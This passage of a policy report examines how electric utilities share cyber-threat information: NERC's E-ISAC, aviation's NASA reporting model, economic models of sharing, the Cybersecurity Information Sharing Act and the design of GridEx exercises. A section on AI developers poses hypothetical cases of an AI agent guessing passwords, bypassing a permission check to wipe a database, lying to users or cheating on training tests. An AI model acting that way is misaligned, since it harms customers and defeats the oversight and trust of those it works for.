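In May NERC reported that the meetings had become monthly, citing the SolarWinds compromise, disclosed in December 2020, as an example. E-ISAC analysts told the standards staff how the intruders worked, whether the tainted software could have given them control of systems that the standards cover, and what companies could do about it. They also described in general terms how far the problem had spread in the electricity sector. The code barred them from revealing what members had volunteered about their own exposure or the effect on their networks.

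Five months after the disclosure, NERC had not decided whether the standards needed to change, and its experts were still discussing the question informally. In February its trustees, citing recent cybersecurity events, had withdrawn a proposed standard that might have let more companies classify their systems as low-risk. NERC did not attribute that decision to anything the E-ISAC supplied.

The general picture was probably enough to show whether the standards addressed this kind of attack. It would have been less useful for showing whether companies that followed the standards fared better than those that did not. The E-ISAC could answer that question without naming anyone by grouping companies by the protections they had in place and reporting totals for each group.

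### How aviation keeps reports away from the regulator

Aviation faced the same difficulty in the 1970s and chose a different design. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established channel for warning TWA's.

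The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines American pilots, started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA does aviation research but has no power over pilots. It still runs the program, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

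A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with a detachable strip for the sender's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the strip with a date stamp, keep no copy of it, and add anonymized reports to a public database. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached.

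An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, with the same exceptions. The FAA also offers limited immunity. If it learns of a violation by another route, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license if they sent NASA a report within ten days, which they can prove with the stamped strip. The immunity covers only inadvertent violations by people whom the FAA has not found in violation during the previous five years.

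NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The immunity gives pilots a reason to file whenever they think they might have broken a rule, whatever they think of NASA's independence. Because the effect of the immunity can't be separated from the effect of having NASA receive the reports, the total doesn't show that moving the E-ISAC would bring in more reports.

The company with the contractor's account would do better under aviation's terms. It could report within ten days of finding the intruder and keep its receipt, and when auditors found the account, it would receive a recorded violation but no fine. But the five-year condition would exclude many large utilities, which manage thousands of accounts and devices under the standards and seldom go that long without a violation. An account that stayed open for five months is also harder to call inadvertent than a misheard altitude. NERC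 and FERC would have to write different conditions for companies and decide how much negligence to forgive in return for a report.

NASA's practice of returning the name to the reporter also suits mistakes that are over by the time the pilot lands. The E-ISAC may have to stay in contact with a utility for days while an intruder is still on the utility's network, so it has to know who is reporting and keep that identity confidential for longer.

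The aviation system weakens the funding argument for keeping the E-ISAC inside NERC. The FAA pays for the program that NASA runs, so a regulator can fund a reporting channel without receiving the reports. NERC could in principle do the same, if FERC agreed to that use of NERC's assessments. The E-ISAC's relationships with utilities would be harder to move, because it has dealt with them from inside NERC since 1999, whereas the FAA's program was about a year old when NASA took over.

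## Why companies share threat information or withhold it

A company would have reasons not to report to a sharing center even if no regulator could ever see the report. Staff have to write it while also dealing with the break-in. It may leak to customers or to a lawyer looking for clients, and it may save a competitor from the same expensive mistake. Most of the benefit goes to other companies. The separation rule doesn't address these problems because it only controls what compliance staff learn.

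Economists began studying the problem soon after the first ISACs opened. Two of their models, published two years apart, give quite different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about competition.

### Relying on the other firm's work

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) describes two firms that each hold valuable data. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and a breach would cost it a fixed amount. More spending makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns, so a firm on its own spends until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Each firm also shares some fraction of what it learns from its spending, which lowers the other firm's risk.

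In the simplest version, shared knowledge is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. If two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns, each cuts its spending to about $6.7 million because the knowledge it receives is worth the other $3.3 million. Both firms are as secure as before, and each saves a third of its budget. President Clinton presumably wanted the ISACs to make infrastructure safer, but in this version they would only have saved firms money.

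Under other assumptions about how the two kinds of knowledge combine, security can rise or fall. In one numerical example, a firm that would lose 100 in a breach cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 percent to 0.194 percent. The firm still gains, because it saves more on security than the extra risk costs it. On a power grid, though, some of that extra risk would fall on neighbors, which the firm's calculation ignores.

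All of this assumes that someone can make the firms share. In Gordon and colleagues' model, sending information costs nothing, but firms that are free to choose still share nothing. If firm A shares more, firm B spends less on its own security. B then has less information to share in return, so A ends up worse off for having shared. The same is true for B, so neither firm shares, although both would gain if they kept to an agreement to do so.

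The effect disappears for a firm that gets nothing back anyway, because it loses nothing when B spends less. A large utility with its own security team may be close to that position with a cooperative that has one computer specialist, so a small benefit to the utility might be enough to make it share.

Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses from breaches, minus a fixed rebate, so that each has as much reason to protect its partner as itself. But the sharing center would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, and few utilities would agree to pay for another company's breach. Gordon and colleagues also suggest subsidies tied to how much a member shares, government-backed insurance and regulation. The E-ISAC doesn't reward sharing in any of these ways, and members get the same bulletins whether or not they report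 anything.

The evidence available in 2003 was consistent with the model but limited. The paper cites a 2002 magazine survey that asked whom respondents' companies notify after a security incident. About 48 percent of those who answered the question said no one, and fewer than 10 percent said an ISAC. Most ISACs were only a few years old, so many respondents may not have had one to tell.

### Competition for customers

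Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out competition by assuming that a breach at one firm does not change the other's profits. They remarked that a firm that gained from a rival's breach would have reason enough to withhold information.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models competition between two firms that sell similar products. The firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can directly hurt a firm, because the information may leak and frighten customers. The paper cites a case from January 2003, when the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, claiming that CERT had passed the firm's findings about software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors.

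In this model, sharing also has a benefit, because customers trust a firm more if they know it is learning from its competitor's experience. So when firm A shares, demand for B's product rises. B can then charge more, which puts less pressure on A to cut its own price. A benefits more from this when customers can switch between the two more easily. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore conclude that firms share more in competitive industries, and also that larger firms share more. Sharing by one firm leads the other to share and invest more, whereas in the earlier model it led the other to do less.

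If customers aren't reassured, neither firm shares anything. The result also weakens if shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, because the rival can then cut its prices.

Probably few households know or care whether their utility belongs to the E-ISAC. The assumption that customers care is easier to believe of the security vendors Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind, which sold to large corporations. A bank choosing an AI model might well ask whether the developer hears about other developers' failures.

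Part of the firms' gain in this model comes from higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that sharing makes society better off, as long as the firms don't use their meetings to fix prices. They want the law to allow cooperation on security and forbid cooperation on price. Both papers use theoretical models with only two firms, so neither can settle how a center with hundreds of members will behave.

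### A worked example

A repeated game with invented numbers illustrates how the costs interact. In every round, two firms each learn something that would help the other. A report is worth 5 to the firm that receives it and costs the sender 3, of which 2 is expected liability (the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by its cost) and 1 is staff time.

Each firm gains 2 per round if both report and nothing if neither does. But whatever the other firm does, a firm is 3 better off in that round if it keeps quiet, so neither would report if there were only one round.

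Repeated exchanges can make reporting worthwhile. Suppose each firm reports until the other goes silent, then stops for good. If both keep reporting, each gains 2 in every round. A firm that goes silent gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. Let w be the weight a firm gives the next round compared with the present one, so that at w = 0.9 a gain of 10 next round counts as 9 now. Reporting forever is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w), which is at least 5 only if w is 3/5 or more. In general, the threshold is the sender's loss from a report divided by the receiver's gain.

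| Situation | Cost of sending a report worth 5 | Lowest weight on the next round at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | 3 | 3/5 |
| Law removes the liability | 1 | 1/5 |
| Law removes the liability, but the rival's gain costs the sender 3 | 4 | 4/5 |
| No legal protection, and the rival's gain costs the sender 3 | 6 | None |

Legal protection makes sharing much easier to sustain between firms that don't compete. At least with these numbers, it also makes sharing possible between rivals, though still difficult.

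The weight a company gives to the next round depends on more than its patience. It is lower if useful reports are rare or if one firm may soon leave the market. It would also be lower for an AI developer that expects the next year or two to decide who leads the industry.

The threat to stop reporting works only if each firm can tell when the other is withholding reports. That is hard in electricity, where a firm may report nothing for a year because nothing happened. The E-ISAC also removes names from reports, so members usually can't see who contributed, and it doesn't cut off members that contribute nothing. Fear of losing other members' reports therefore probably explains little of why utilities share.

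### Utilities and AI developers

A better explanation is that a utility has less to lose by sharing than most companies do. Most utilities that deliver power have a monopoly in their own area, so if an intruder breaks into one, its neighbor gains no customers. The neighbor may even suffer, because the two share a grid. If a safer neighbor is worth 1 to the sender in the worked example, the sender loses nothing on balance by reporting once the law has removed the liability. It has no reason to withhold the report, even if it expects nothing back.

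State regulators let investor-owned utilities charge customers for reasonable spending, including on security, and public and cooperative utilities set their rates to cover their costs. Utilities therefore have less reason to save money by relying on their neighbors' security work than companies that can't recover their costs this way.

Power plant owners have more mixed incentives. In much of the United States they compete in wholesale markets, where one plant's outage can raise the price the others receive. A generating company might reasonably hesitate to tell competitors that an attack is about to force it offline. But warnings about an intruder's methods seldom need to mention a coming outage.

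Taken at face value, Gal-Or and Ghose's model predicts the least sharing among local monopolies, because they have no price competition to soften. Yet the electricity industry, where many utilities are local monopolies, has one of the better-established sharing centers. The reasons must lie outside the model, in the shared grid and the center's compulsory funding, neither of which AI developers have.

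AI developers are direct rivals. Many of their business customers can switch models fairly cheaply, so a competitor could use news that a model deleted a customer's files to win business. People harmed by a model could ask a court to make the developer hand over its reports. An honest explanation of why a model misbehaved may also reveal how the developer trained it, and the fix may be worth more to a rival than the warning. In the table, these risks belong in the rows where sharing hurts the sender and helps a rival.

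But the rivals buy chips and rent computing capacity from some of the same few suppliers and build on the same free software, so a weakness in any of these exposes several of them at once. Some outside evaluators test models from more than one developer, so a flaw in a test or a break-in at the evaluator would concern every developer that uses it. Developers also face some of the same attackers, including people who want to steal their models.

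AI developers also share a reputation, though how much is uncertain. If one developer's model does something embarrassing, some of its customers may go to a rival. If a model causes a disaster, customers may lose confidence in all such models and governments may restrict the whole industry. So the incentive to help a rival probably grows with the severity of the failure that sharing could prevent. Developers would then have the most reason to share near misses that could have become disasters, and the least to share routine failures, which are presumably much more common.

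Companies' willingness to share also depends on the kind of information. The network address of someone who tried to steal a model reveals almost nothing about how the developer works, so rivals can exchange it with little risk. AI developers who share voluntarily will probably start with information about outside attackers and report their own models' failures late, if at all.

### What US law protects

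To make reporting easier, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure with other companies or the government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it.

The Act's definition of an indicator covers information needed to describe malicious scouting of a network, a security vulnerability, a way around a security control, or a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an intruder in. It also covers an intruder's remote control of a machine, the harm an incident causes or could cause, and most other attributes of a threat. The strange file and the exposed controller in the invented case of the town's utility would qualify. Reports of drones, cut fences and gunfire would not, because the Act counts only threats that act on or through an information system. Much of what the E-ISAC asks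 its members to share therefore falls outside the Act.

Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving qualifying information under the Act's rules. One rule requires the company to first remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. The protection doesn't extend to the incident itself. If an intruder steals customers' records, the customers can still sue over the theft, and the company's lawyers may still worry about what its report admits. The worked example overstates the protection by assuming that the law removes all of the liability.

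The Act's antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another deal with a threat. It doesn't cover fixing prices, dividing up markets, or exchanging price and cost information. Gal-Or and Ghose had recommended a similar distinction ten years earlier.

The Act also exempts shared indicators from federal, state and local open-records laws. Without this exemption, a town-owned utility, as a public body, might have to give its reports to anyone who asked. Recipients must respect lawful restrictions that the sender places on an indicator, which may give a Traffic Light marking some legal backing that the protocol lacks on its own.

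The Act bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using indicators that companies give the federal government as a basis for regulating those companies' lawful activities, including through enforcement. Governments may still use the indicators when writing cybersecurity rules. NERC's code is stricter because it also restricts standards writers. Utilities still need the separation rule because NERC is a private corporation, so the Act's limit doesn't apply to it.

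Sharing remains voluntary. The Act gives federal agencies no power to require reports or to withhold their own indicators from companies that don't report. The government therefore can't make the threat that sustains sharing in the worked example, although a private center could.

### When the model itself misbehaves

Whether the Act would protect a report about an AI model's own misbehavior depends on what the model did. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition does not require a human attacker. If an AI agent guesses a password and gets into another company's server, a report of how it did so clearly describes a cybersecurity threat.

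Other cases fit less well. An agent that works around a permission check to wipe a customer's database has found a way to defeat a security control, so a report about it probably qualifies. If the customer had allowed the agent to delete records and it deleted the wrong ones, the effort is harder to call unauthorized. A model that lies to its user, gives dangerous medical advice or cheats on a test during training may not threaten any information system. Parts of the definition also require "malicious" activity, and lawyers could disagree about whether software can be malicious.

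The Act also excludes actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service or license agreement. That could matter for distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He said there was a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that it would benefit from new ones for things like distillation attacks (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

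On this reading, the protection is strongest for reports about outside attackers, which are also the reports that rivals lose the least by sharing. A developer that reported its own model's deception to a competitor would probably be in the last row of the table, where the sender loses more than the receiver gains.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025, and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. The Act has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest of several short extensions moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

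The obstacle is only loosely connected to cybersecurity. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked any long-term renewal that lacks an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House put a ten-year extension into its annual defense bill, which it passed in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. That provision would also add a definition of AI to the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On November 1, thirty-five associations urged Congress to keep the provision. They included the main trade groups for investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*.

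The Senate had not passed its own defense bill by then. When lawmakers returned to Washington on November 30, they also had no agreement on funding the government after December 11. Another stopgap appeared inevitable, and the White House suggested one that could run through March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Congress has been using such bills to extend the Act, so the Act may well be extended for a few more months.

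The associations told Congress that fast sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. The year of short extensions was a rough test of that claim, and Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were new to sharing from starting or sharing more. This is one person's impression, and the Act was in force for much of that year, but it is the result to expect from the worked example. Companies that already trust each other and expect to keep exchanging reports can do so despite some extra legal risk. Newcomers, which would include most AI companies, have no such history.

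### Private talks with the government

The Act protects exchanges of technical information, but executives and officials also need to discuss weaknesses and plans. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and open their records, and few utilities would describe the weak points of their networks under those conditions.

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council and exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. This let councils of companies, including the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, meet officials privately and give them joint advice. The department ended the arrangement in March 2025. Companies could still talk to officials one at a time, but a group that gave joint advice risked having to do so in public.

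The department replaced the council with ANCHOR-CI in 2026. Since the department could end the earlier council without a vote in Congress, companies have reason to ask how long the new one will last. An AI developer would have even more reason, because competitors as well as officials might hear what it shared, and it couldn't take that information back if the protection later ended.

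## How a GridEx exercise is designed and run

A utility may go years without a serious attack to report, so its staff get most of their response practice from exercises. GridEx is the largest such exercise for the North American grid. It has two halves that work quite differently.

### Kinds of exercise

American emergency planners share a vocabulary for exercises, much of it from the Department of Homeland Security. In a tabletop, people sit together and talk through what they would do. This is inexpensive and quickly shows whether two people each think the other is in charge, but it won't reveal that a number on the emergency contact list is out of date. A drill practices a single task, such as phoning every neighboring control center on the backup line, and would catch that error.

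In a functional exercise, people do their own jobs in real time, using their organization's actual plans, in response to simulated events. For example, a dispatcher decides to send a repair crew, but no truck leaves the depot, whereas in a full-scale exercise one would.

A live test acts on real equipment. In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory sent commands that repeatedly opened and closed a diesel generator's circuit breakers at the wrong moments until it shook apart. The test showed that a cyberattack could physically destroy a generator, which a discussion could not have shown. Few utilities would want to run such a test on equipment that serves customers.

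Distributed play, the larger of GridEx's two parts, is mainly a functional exercise, though an organization can choose to play it as a tabletop. *GridEx VII Lessons Learned Report* (Sythe, 2024) describes it as real-time, decentralized and operational. The other part is a tabletop for executives. Drills also take place before the exercise. PJM, which operates the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, set aside two hours to test phones on November 3, 2025, two weeks before GridEx VIII.

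### Writing the script

Preparation takes more than a year. NERC planned to open registration for GridEx VIII planners in the fall of 2024, a year before the exercise. Registration for the 2027 exercise, GridEx IX, was open by October 2026, according to Gate 15 (2026), a security consultancy that interviewed the program's manager.

The E-ISAC's planning team writes a baseline scenario that describes the attacker, how the attack unfolds and the kinds of damage it does. Utility planners review drafts with the team in a series of meetings. They produce a master scenario event list, which lists when each inject arrives, who receives it and what the planners expect the recipient to do.

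An entry might say that at 10:40 on the first morning, someone playing a sheriff's deputy phones the control room about a cut fence at a substation. It would also list the expected responses, such as a call to the company's security manager and a report to the E-ISAC. An observer can then note whether each response happened and how long it took.

The E-ISAC does not know the weak points of every utility's network, and most utilities would not want to describe them. So each organization appoints local planners, who use the E-ISAC's materials to build their own version of the exercise, as ASIS International's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024) describes. The planners choose which kinds of attack their colleagues will face. In 2017 they could also choose to observe instead of play, according to NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV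 Lessons Learned* (2018).

PJM coordinated the versions of GridEx VIII written by the companies in its region. *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025), a presentation by PJM's lead operator trainer, asked each participant to write one to three injects of its own. PJM held its kickoff meeting in May and met planners monthly. It discussed each organization's injects individually in July and August, took final versions by September 5, and allowed no changes after September 30.

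The freeze matters because the companies share a grid. If one company's inject destroys a transformer, its neighbor's operators should see power shift onto their own lines, and PJM's operators should see both. A change in the last week could leave the three control rooms working from different versions of the event. PJM also chose a moment in early September for a snapshot of its system, which gives a simulator realistic starting conditions.

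Local planners have to know the script, so the exercise can't surprise them. At a large utility this means a few trainers miss the practice, but at a utility with one security specialist, the person who most needs the practice may be the one who wrote the attack.

Planners at big companies can become very experienced. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx for the E-ISAC, coordinated five consecutive GridEx exercises for the utility Eversource at its Connecticut control center, managing its injects and building scenarios for its simulator.

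### What happens on the day

Players stay at their own workplaces. According to a registration page from the security training organization SANS, they receive injects in sequence over two days and use online tools that describe the simulated conditions. A control cell in the Washington area manages distributed play across the continent and gathers lessons.

Players also see invented news broadcasts and social media posts, including false rumors, on a closed site. A utility's press office may have to answer a claim that the company knew about the attack in advance while its engineers are still working out what failed. Without this coverage, the exercise would leave out much of what takes up executives' time in a real emergency.

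GridEx takes place "in a simulated environment", NERC's president, Jim Robb, told S&P Global (2021), and nobody attacks or switches off real equipment. Malware is usually just described in an email, and a transformer destroyed in the scenario keeps working in reality. Operators who need to see the grid respond use a training simulator, in which a copy of the control-room software displays a mathematical model of the system, while another crew runs the actual grid. PJM required operators and trainers who wanted continuing-education credit (up to about 16 hours) to be fully dedicated to the exercise.

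The main danger to the real grid is that someone mistakes the exercise for a real event. If a player phones a sheriff who is not taking part and reports an explosion, real deputies may drive to the substation. Players therefore announce that each message is part of an exercise and call only people on an agreed list. PJM's deadline for contact details was a month before play.

Players are also supposed to struggle. Matt Duncan, a NERC official, told CyberScoop for *'GridEx' offers stiff security test for an industry that welcomes the challenge* that the exercise was "purposely designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations". An easy scenario would only confirm that the plans work when little goes wrong. GridEx therefore has no pass mark, and the E-ISAC can't treat a control room that loses track of events as having failed.

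The review starts within each organization, where players usually talk over the day with their planners straight away, while they still remember what they did. After GridEx VIII, PJM (2025) scheduled an hour on December 3 to collect lessons from its participants. Each organization keeps its own detailed findings, and the E-ISAC combines what planners send it into an after-action report with a public version. The GridEx VIII report came out on March 2, 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, it covers both halves of the exercise and lists improvements planned for 2027.

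### Distributed play in GridEx VII

GridEx VII, held on November 14 and 15, 2023, simulated a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state. Distributed play had five moves, or stages of the story, each with its own batch of injects. GridEx VI also had five moves, according to ASIS International's *North American Companies Dive into Continent’s Largest Grid Security Exercise*. GridEx VIII had five as well, numbered from zero. PJM ran Move 0 in the week before the exercise and Moves 1 to 4 on the two main days.

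Each of the 252 organizations that played GridEx VII wrote its own version of the scenario, so no single account fits them all. The company and injects below are invented to show the decisions players face at each stage of such a scenario. The company owns high-voltage lines and runs its own control center.

In Move 0, a participating company's staff learn that a maintenance supplier's account has tried to log in at odd hours, though nothing has broken. They have to decide whether to call the E-ISAC and whether the event counts as an attempted compromise under CIP-008, which would require a report by a set deadline. Companies face the same decision in ordinary weeks and usually do nothing. Several other companies may have received similar injects, so if none of them share what they saw, nobody sees the pattern before the attack begins.

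In Move 1, a substation stops sending readings just as a camera shows people at its fence. The control room treats this as a reliability problem, the security desk as a break-in, and the IT staff as a possible network fault. Someone has to decide that these are one event, put one person in charge and start the company's incident plan. Otherwise, the three teams will work separately and each call the same police department.

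In Move 2, malware appears on the company's business network and may be spreading toward the control system. Disconnecting the two would probably contain it, but operators would lose data they normally rely on, and the company might have to send people to substations to read meters and phone in the readings. Staff have to decide before they know whether the malware can reach the control system, because if they wait for better evidence, disconnecting could come too late.

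By Move 3, gunfire has disabled two large transformers and the remaining lines can't carry enough power. Operators must disconnect some customers to prevent cascading outages. They need to know which feeders supply hospitals, water pumps and gas compressors, since cutting power to a compressor may stop the flow of fuel to a power plant. At the same time, the phone network fails and someone posts a false claim that the company is protecting wealthy suburbs. The press office can't reply until the control room staff explain what they did and why.

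In Move 4 the attacks have stopped and the company has to recover. The police want to preserve the substation as a crime scene, but the repair crew wants to start work. Spare transformers of the right size are scarce, and a neighboring company wants the same spare. Engineers must also decide when they trust their computers enough to reconnect them, because an intruder with a hidden way in could return once the computers are back online.

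These decisions rarely change the scenario. If the company disconnects its networks early in Move 1, the malware in Move 2 no longer makes sense, and the planner has to improvise or ask the players to ignore a good decision. A simulated grid responds to operators' actions, but the attacker's actions follow the event list. No single simulator connects the whole continent, so a mistake in one control room affects another only if someone phones or a planner has written the effect into the scenario.

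### The executive tabletop

The executive tabletop is a discussion among industry executives and government officials. It can jump ahead by weeks, so it can cover problems executives would face that take too long to simulate in two days of real-time play. The GridEx VII tabletop involved 75 organizations, according to ASIS International. It had four acts, beginning with lost telemetry between control centers and ending with a month without electricity markets.

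Telemetry is the stream of readings that control centers send one another about line flows and generator output. Without it, each center can still see its own equipment but little of its neighbors', which was part of what went wrong in the 2003 blackout. An operator who can't see a neighbor's overloaded line can't tell whether losing one more line would start a cascade, so the N-1 rule becomes hard to apply.

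The executives therefore have to decide how cautiously to run the system. They could reduce the power flowing between regions and run more expensive local plants, which leaves a margin for what they can't see. They could also have operators read key figures to each other by phone, though that takes people away from other work and covers only a few of the thousands of readings. If the telemetry that still arrives might be false, someone also has to decide when operators should stop trusting it.

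In the last part of the exercise, executives and officials work out how to pay for electricity. In much of the United States, regional grid operators such as PJM hold auctions that determine which power plants run and what they earn. If an attack disables the computers that run the auctions, operators can directly order plants to run, which is probably enough for a few hours. Over a month, though, plant owners have to buy fuel without knowing what price they will receive, and some may run out of cash or credit. The executives and officials have to decide who sets a price, whether to guarantee owners' costs and how to share the bill among customers later.

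Real suspensions have been shorter. In June 2022 Australia's market operator suspended the country's main electricity spot market for about nine days because it could not keep supply secure under the market's price rules. It ordered generators to run and settled compensation afterwards. In a month-long suspension under attack, the operator might also lack reliable records of which plants had run.

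Control-room operators can't make these decisions, so the people who can commit a company's money, suspend a regulation or ask a government for emergency powers have their own exercise. But these executives only discuss what their organizations would do. If a chief executive says crews will staff every important substation within four hours, nobody at the table has to find the crews. Distributed play could test that promise if planners wrote it into the next scenario.

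### GridEx VIII

GridEx VIII followed on November 18 and 19, 2025, with its executive tabletop on November 20. In PJM's version, a heat wave and wildfires weakened the grid. A hostile state then attacked it with malware and physically attacked high-voltage substations, and communications broke down. PJM also planned the loss of eDART, the online tool its members use to report equipment outages, so they would have to report outages another way when there were the most to report.

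Minnkota, a cooperative based in North Dakota, described its own version of the exercise in *Controlled chaos*. In it, a hostile state called "Crimsonia" used malware named Icy Gunk and Group Think. Players also dealt with supply disruptions, a misinformation campaign and attackers with chainsaws, who could cut down the wooden poles that carry many power lines.

Other parts of the scenario reflected newer worries. It included a sporting event and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). Drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard that connects a nuclear plant to the grid, Utility Dive reported. Players could detect and report the drones but probably not stop them, because US aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft and leave utilities few legal options.

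One objective of the exercise was to document the state of communications technology and find where it needed backups. Emergency planners call a ranked set of channels PACE, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A control center might move from its usual data link to ordinary phones, then satellite phones, then radio. Players who lose the first two channels in an exercise may discover that the other two, though listed separately, depend on the same local cable.

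Gas, water and telecommunications organizations also took part, according to SecurityWeek (2025). A utility can therefore call a real phone company about a simulated outage, rather than a planner playing that role, and may learn that the phone company relies on the same fuel supplier for its generators.

### Smaller utilities

The full exercise takes more planning than many small utilities can manage. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes two simpler formats that the E-ISAC added for 2025. Graham is the chief security and compliance officer of Basin Electric, a power cooperative.

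GridEx-in-a-Box provides two short scenarios, one cyber and one physical, each with a shortened event list. The utility selects the ready-made injects that suit its systems. The Tabletop Scenario is a slide deck, with notes for the discussion leader, that lets a small team talk through roles and decisions without real-time play.

A utility can use either format at another time, which helps if its only planner was busy in November. But it then practices without other organizations, so it doesn't learn whether a neighboring utility would answer its calls.

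Graham adds that companies have a practical reason to take part, because the exercise can count toward tests that NERC's standards require. CIP-008 requires covered companies to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months, and CIP-003 has a 36-month requirement. GridEx takes place every 24 months, so it can't meet the 15-month requirement alone, and Graham suggests using the smaller formats in the years between.

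When a company counts GridEx as a required test, compliance staff become involved again. The company has to keep records of the test and any lessons, and auditors can ask for them because the separation rule doesn't cover a company's own files. Players may speak freely during the exercise, but whoever writes up the company's mistakes has some reason to be cautious.

### Why the participation figures don't compare

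GridEx began in 2011 with about 75 organizations. More than 370 took part in 2025, but the number did not rise steadily in between.

| Exercise | Year | Organizations | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx I | 2011 | About 75 | — |
| GridEx II | 2013 | 234 | More than 2,000 |
| GridEx III | 2015 | 364 | 4,400 |
| GridEx IV | 2017 | 450 | 6,500 |
| GridEx V | 2019 | More than 425 | 7,000 |
| GridEx VI | 2021 | 293 | More than 700 planners |
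| GridEx VII | 2023 | 252 | Thousands |
| GridEx VIII | 2025 | More than 370 | — |

The drop after 2019 is at least partly due to a change in who could register. Since GridEx VI, only E-ISAC members and partners have been able to sign up, while earlier exercises were open to others. In 2017 organizations could also register as observers, so the older totals may include some that only watched. The fall from 450 to 252 is therefore not enough to tell whether utilities lost interest.

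Sources also differ on how many people took part in GridEx V. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training* gives more than 6,500, while NERC's *GridEx V Report Recommends Emergency Response Plan Reviews, Enhanced Cross-Sector Coordination* gives 7,000. Late counting could explain a gap this small.

The gap for GridEx VI is much larger. NERC's report counted 293 organizations, but some of the trade press reported more than 700. The larger number probably comes from a NERC announcement that "more than 700 planners" had led their organizations' efforts. Several planners can work for one organization, so both of NERC's numbers could be right, and the trade press may have mistaken planners for organizations.

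Players are harder to count than organizations. PJM told planners and trainers to register with the E-ISAC, but an operator who plays for one shift may never appear on a list, so any total for players depends on each organization's estimate. The number of organizations is easier to establish, but it is a poor measure of the exercise's size, because a company with 300 players and a town utility with two each count once. NERC's map of GridEx VIII also assigns a company that operates in several states to the state where it has its headquarters, so a state with few participating organizations on the map may still have had many players.

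The comparison between 2023 and 2025 is sounder because both exercises came after the membership requirement. Participation rose by 48 percent, according to the American Public Power Association, and the number of small and medium utilities rose by 70 percent. Some of that increase reflects the easier formats. Joining with a slide deck is useful, but much less so than running a simulator for two days, and both count equally toward the total.

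## What GridEx has found and how far its findings can be trusted

High participation shows that utilities think GridEx is worth their time, but not that it makes the grid safer. Suppose operators try the control room's satellite phone during the exercise and find that the subscription has lapsed. The exercise has exposed a gap, which the company closes when it renews the subscription and makes somebody responsible for checking it. If a storm takes down the phone network two years later and the control room uses the satellite phone to reach neighboring operators in minutes instead of hours, the exercise has improved a real response.

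NERC has published a good deal about the gaps GridEx has found and less about what anyone did to close them. Claims about real emergencies are the hardest to check.

### What the last two exercises recommended

After the GridEx VII tabletop, the E-ISAC recommended that industry and government look at ways to keep voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider. It also recommended better arrangements for running the grid during long electricity market outages, and closer coordination between industry and the federal governments in a large crisis.

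These recommendations follow closely from the tabletop's script, which began with lost telemetry and ended with a month without markets. Because the planners chose those topics beforehand, the advice doesn't show that a market shutdown is a bigger danger than, say, a shortage of spare transformers. The exercise could still reveal questions that nobody had settled, such as who would set the price of electricity during the shutdown.

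Drones were a prominent topic in the GridEx VIII report of March 2026. NERC's main recommendation on drones was for the US and Canadian governments to work with industry to "identify legally accessible technology" and to clarify what help the governments could offer, according to Utility Dive. Agencies had given participants varying guidance about which laws apply to detecting drones and which equipment is allowed. This uncertainty affects work utilities already do, because they use detectors to learn what normal drone traffic near a site looks like.

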